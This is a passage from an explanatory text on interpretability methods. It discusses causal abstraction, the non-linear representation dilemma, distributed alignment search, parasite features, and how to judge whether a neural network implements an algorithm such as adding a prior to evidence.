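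u = 0.6p + 0.8e  v = 0.8p − 0.6e

A later stage computes the sum p + e as 1.4u + 0.2v. In run A, u is 1.28 and v is −0.96; in run B, they are −1.08 and −0.44. Pasting B's u into run A gives a sum of −1.70, and pasting B's v gives 1.70. Neither is 0.6, the sum that swapping the prior would give, so an experimenter who swapped single neurons would conclude that the network has no separate prior.

The experimenter can undo the mixing, because p = 0.6u + 0.8v and e = 0.8u − 0.6v. They can compute p and e in run A, replace p with −1, and convert back to u and v. That sets u to 0.68 and v to −1.76, and the later stage gets 0.6.

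In the account of Geiger and colleagues, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after an admissible re-description of its variables. The re-description must be reversible, so that it loses no information. They report that researchers who examined a network trained on the same-or-different task found no groups of neurons that fitted the circuit, but that rotating a layer's activity was enough to reveal it.

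Whether interventions show that a network implements an algorithm depends largely on which re-descriptions of the network are allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which one variable, D₁, records whether the first pair match, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and D₁ is not used. If we define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ agree", the second circuit can be re-described as the first. To set B₁ to "different", an experimenter has to override D₁ and also change D₂'s rule so that it answers "yes" only if the second pair differ. The outputs then match the first circuit's in every case. But most people would say that the second circuit never compares the two relations.

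### Every network, every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the re-description the account is trivial again. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
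- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps of values that occur on some input, which are the ones researchers use. No two inputs share a pattern of activity, so each pattern identifies its input, and the mapping can label it with the values the algorithm would have on that input. A swap then creates combinations of labels that no input produces. The mapping assigns each of these combinations to an unused pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give. Such patterns always exist because a layer of real-valued neurons has far more possible states than there are inputs.

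Here the mapping performs all of the algorithm's computation, much as the decoder performs all the inference in the readout fallacy. For example, a mapping for the shuffled look-up table could list the cue and measurement for each of the 162 rows. To put B's prior into run A, the mapping would look up row 17, keep the measurement, change the cue, and find the row for the new combination. That row contains 0.646, so the table would pass the swapped-prior test.

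Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such mappings in practice using *distributed alignment search*, which trains the mapping until swaps in the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They scored each mapping by its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new swaps after which the network's top answer matched the algorithm's.

The networks for the same-or-different task were small, with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear mappings, the accuracy for the circuit fell substantially in the third layer. With flexible non-linear mappings, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the algorithm depended on the choice of mapping. The non-linear mappings still reached over 80% in untrained networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

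They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task where the model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and has to name Juana as the recipient when Kristi gives something away. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear mappings, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached an accuracy of 100%. The two smallest sizes don't learn the task even with full training.

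Networks with random weights can't solve either task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The experiments therefore cover a case that the proof doesn't. In these networks, the mapping supplied both the ability to do the task and the structure of the algorithm.

A proof that a mapping exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In the same-or-different task, a third algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% even with non-linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their mappings, since a mapping trained on only 1,000 swaps could fit those swaps almost perfectly.

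Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. On their view, even a contrived mapping gives an experimenter real control over the system and a way to work out what would happen if the algorithm's variables had any other values. They hold that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining anything. This position is consistent, but anyone who asks whether a network adds a prior to evidence wants an explanation of its answers, and still needs a way to identify the mappings that provide one.

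### Linear mappings only

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotation above. Under this restriction, the random language models no longer fitted the algorithm. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to 100% only at the end.

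A further experiment tested the restriction on networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to say whether "P and Q, or Q and R" is true, where P, Q and R each state that two objects match. One algorithm first works out whether "P and Q" and "Q and R" are true, while the other first works out whether Q is true and whether "P or R" is true. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one algorithm or the other, then looked for both in the second layer.

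| Network trained to use | Mapping | Accuracy for the trained algorithm | Accuracy for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Q, "P or R" | linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| either | non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

Linear mappings identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear ones barely distinguished the two. This is good evidence for restricting the mappings to linear ones, but the training favoured that restriction. It had forced each network to keep the algorithm's variables in fixed groups of neurons, which is the easiest arrangement for a linear mapping to find.

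Other networks may store variables in ways that a linear mapping misses. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that repeat a list of symbols and record each symbol's position in the magnitude of their activity rather than its direction. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues are less confident that such codes are absent, and cite work suggesting that language models represent numbers on a helix. Failing to find an algorithm with a linear mapping is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

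Linear mappings can also make a feature that the network doesn't use appear to affect its output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but whose output is connected to nothing. A linear mapping can combine this neuron with the direction in the activity that controls the verb. Swapping the combined feature between sentences then makes the subject's gender appear to determine the verb. In real models, distributed alignment search found such *parasite features* in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

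A look-up table can also seem to add log-odds when the network contains a neuron that nothing reads. Suppose the table returns the posterior log-odds, t, and the unread neuron holds the prior log-odds, q. We can define the "prior" as q and the "evidence" as t − q, which sum to t. This re-description is linear and reversible.

| | Table's output, t | Idle neuron, q | "Evidence", t − q |
|---|---|---|---|
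| Run A | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Run B | −1.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Run A with B's "prior" | 0.6 | −1 | 1.6 |

Replacing the "prior" while holding the "evidence" fixed forces t to change to 0.6, and the system outputs 0.646. The same mapping gives the right answer for every pair of runs. The system has the same structure as the second circuit of Geiger and colleagues: it contains an unused record of one part of the problem alongside a complete answer.

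The experimenter can expose this by overwriting the idle neuron and leaving t alone, in which case the answer stays at 0.832. In the network with the rotation, u and v both affect the sum, so neither is idle. An intervention test should therefore come with evidence that the network normally uses each direction the mapping relies on. That evidence isn't always easy to get. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that it is hard to define when two directions in a deep network operate independently. Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, and others replied that an intervention may legitimately use directions that are normally inactive.

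### New inputs

A second reply to the triviality result is to require that the mapping work on inputs unlike those used to find it. In their main language experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on new sentences, but these could reuse names from training. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, the non-linear mapping no longer worked in the randomly initialised model. It still worked perfectly in the fully trained model, where a linear mapping also worked reasonably well.

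However, the new inputs have to come from a different distribution than the training inputs. On the same-or-different task, the mappings for random networks reached their 80% on objects that were not in the training set, but those objects came from the same random distribution as the training objects.

The parasite in the look-up table meets even a strict version of this requirement. The mapping q, t − q requires no memorisation, so it works on cues and measurements that the experimenter didn't use to find it, as long as the table has rows for them. The table itself doesn't generalise. If a new cue sets the prior log-odds to −2, a system that adds can output 0.401 for d = 0.8 as soon as it has read the cue, but the table has no row for that cue.

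Researchers need to test both whether the mapping generalizes to new inputs and whether the system does. Geiger and colleagues emphasize the system's generalization. If a child uses the proposed circuit to judge whether two shapes or faces are the same, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to judge whether two arrows are the same. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict whether a language model would solve unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

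Generalisation can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same answers on all possible inputs, like the two for "P and Q, or Q and R". Telling them apart requires examining the network's internals, and the result then depends on the mapping again.

### Simple algorithms and simple mappings

Geiger and colleagues also suggest that simple, compact algorithms tend to be better explanations. They reason that learning seems to favour compact solutions, in both people and networks, so a short description of a task may resemble the solution a good learner finds.

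Preferring simple algorithms is not enough to avoid the triviality result. The algorithm that fitted the random language models was very simple, with a single internal variable, and all the complexity was in the mapping. It makes more sense to count the complexity of the algorithm and the mapping together. For the network with the rotation, the algorithm is one addition and the mapping needs four numbers. For the shuffled table, the algorithm is the same, but the mapping needs 162 entries, as many as the table has rows, so describing the table as an adder is no shorter than listing its contents.

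The language experiment suggests that this measure reflects a real change in the network during training. In the largest Pythia model, only the deepest mapping, with eight layers, worked almost perfectly throughout training. By the end, one or two layers were enough, evidently because the network had come to do more of the computation itself.

Nobody has found a principled way to weigh a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who train probes debated the same question for years without resolving it, and they advise deciding case by case. A practical safeguard is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network and count only how much more accurate the mapping is on the trained network.

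Requiring a simple mapping would not rule out the parasite in the look-up table either, because q and t − q are as simple as a mapping can be. It also does not guarantee a single answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping is not unique even for one network and one algorithm. Two researchers could therefore both show that a network has a prior but disagree about where it is.

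### How close is close enough?

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap. Under the exact definition, a single mismatch means the network does not implement the algorithm, so in practice researchers accept an approximate match. It is unclear how close the match should be.

To show that a network implements an algorithm, the score has to be well above what rival algorithms and untrained networks achieve, so no fixed percentage is enough for every task. When Sutter and colleagues built swaps for the "P and Q, or Q and R" task, half of them changed the correct answer, so a mapping that did nothing would have scored about 50%. The wrong algorithm reached about 75%. We should therefore expect a network that uses a different algorithm to score 75% on that task, and that score doesn't mean that the network implements three quarters of the proposed algorithm.

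The usual score is also too coarse for a posterior, because it counts only the top answer. In the swapped-prior test, the correct probability of +1 is 0.646, while a system that ignored the new prior would still give 0.832. Both favour +1, so both would count as successes. The comparison has to use the probabilities themselves or include swaps that change the favoured answer. A prior log-odds of −2 would change it, because it lowers the correct probability of +1 to 0.401.

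The size of the departure also depends on how fully we specify the algorithm. The multiplier with the wrong noise level computes the evidence in run A as 2.4 instead of 1.6. With B's prior, it gives a probability of 0.802, which is 0.156 higher than Bayes' rule gives with the true noise level. But it exactly matches Bayes' rule with whatever noise level the system has stored.

The hand-built network for the same-or-different task departs from the circuit only in rare cases. For inputs of 0 and 1, it matches the circuit perfectly. For arbitrary numbers, it fails when both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other. Given the pairs (0, 200) and (0, 1), it should answer "yes" because both pairs differ, but its output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "no".

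We can describe this in two ways. Either the network implements the circuit approximately and has made a mistake, or it exactly implements another algorithm that includes the exception for very unequal differences, and so has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that if only exact matches count, the second kind of description is always the right one, because we can always write a network's failures into its algorithm. An internal state could then never misrepresent anything and, as the previous section explained, many philosophers hold that a state that cannot be wrong does not represent.

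To allow for error, we must sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits the network slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons to do so. The less accurate algorithm may be simpler and predict more, or the larger system may tend to correct deviations from it, so that the algorithm is an ideal towards which the system moves. If further training changed the network's weight of 0.99 to 0.999, for example, failures would begin only when one difference was 1,999 times the other, and we could reasonably say that training was removing errors in the comparison of two relations. When the weights are frozen and nobody corrects the network, there is no evidence of this kind, so the only remaining reason to prefer the less accurate algorithm is that it is simpler and predicts more.

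Allowing too much error is as bad as allowing none. In the swapped-prior test, a system that ignores the prior is off by 0.186. A researcher who allowed errors of 0.2 on that swap would have to say that the system applies Bayes' rule but gets the prior wrong, although it is better described as following a rule that has no prior.
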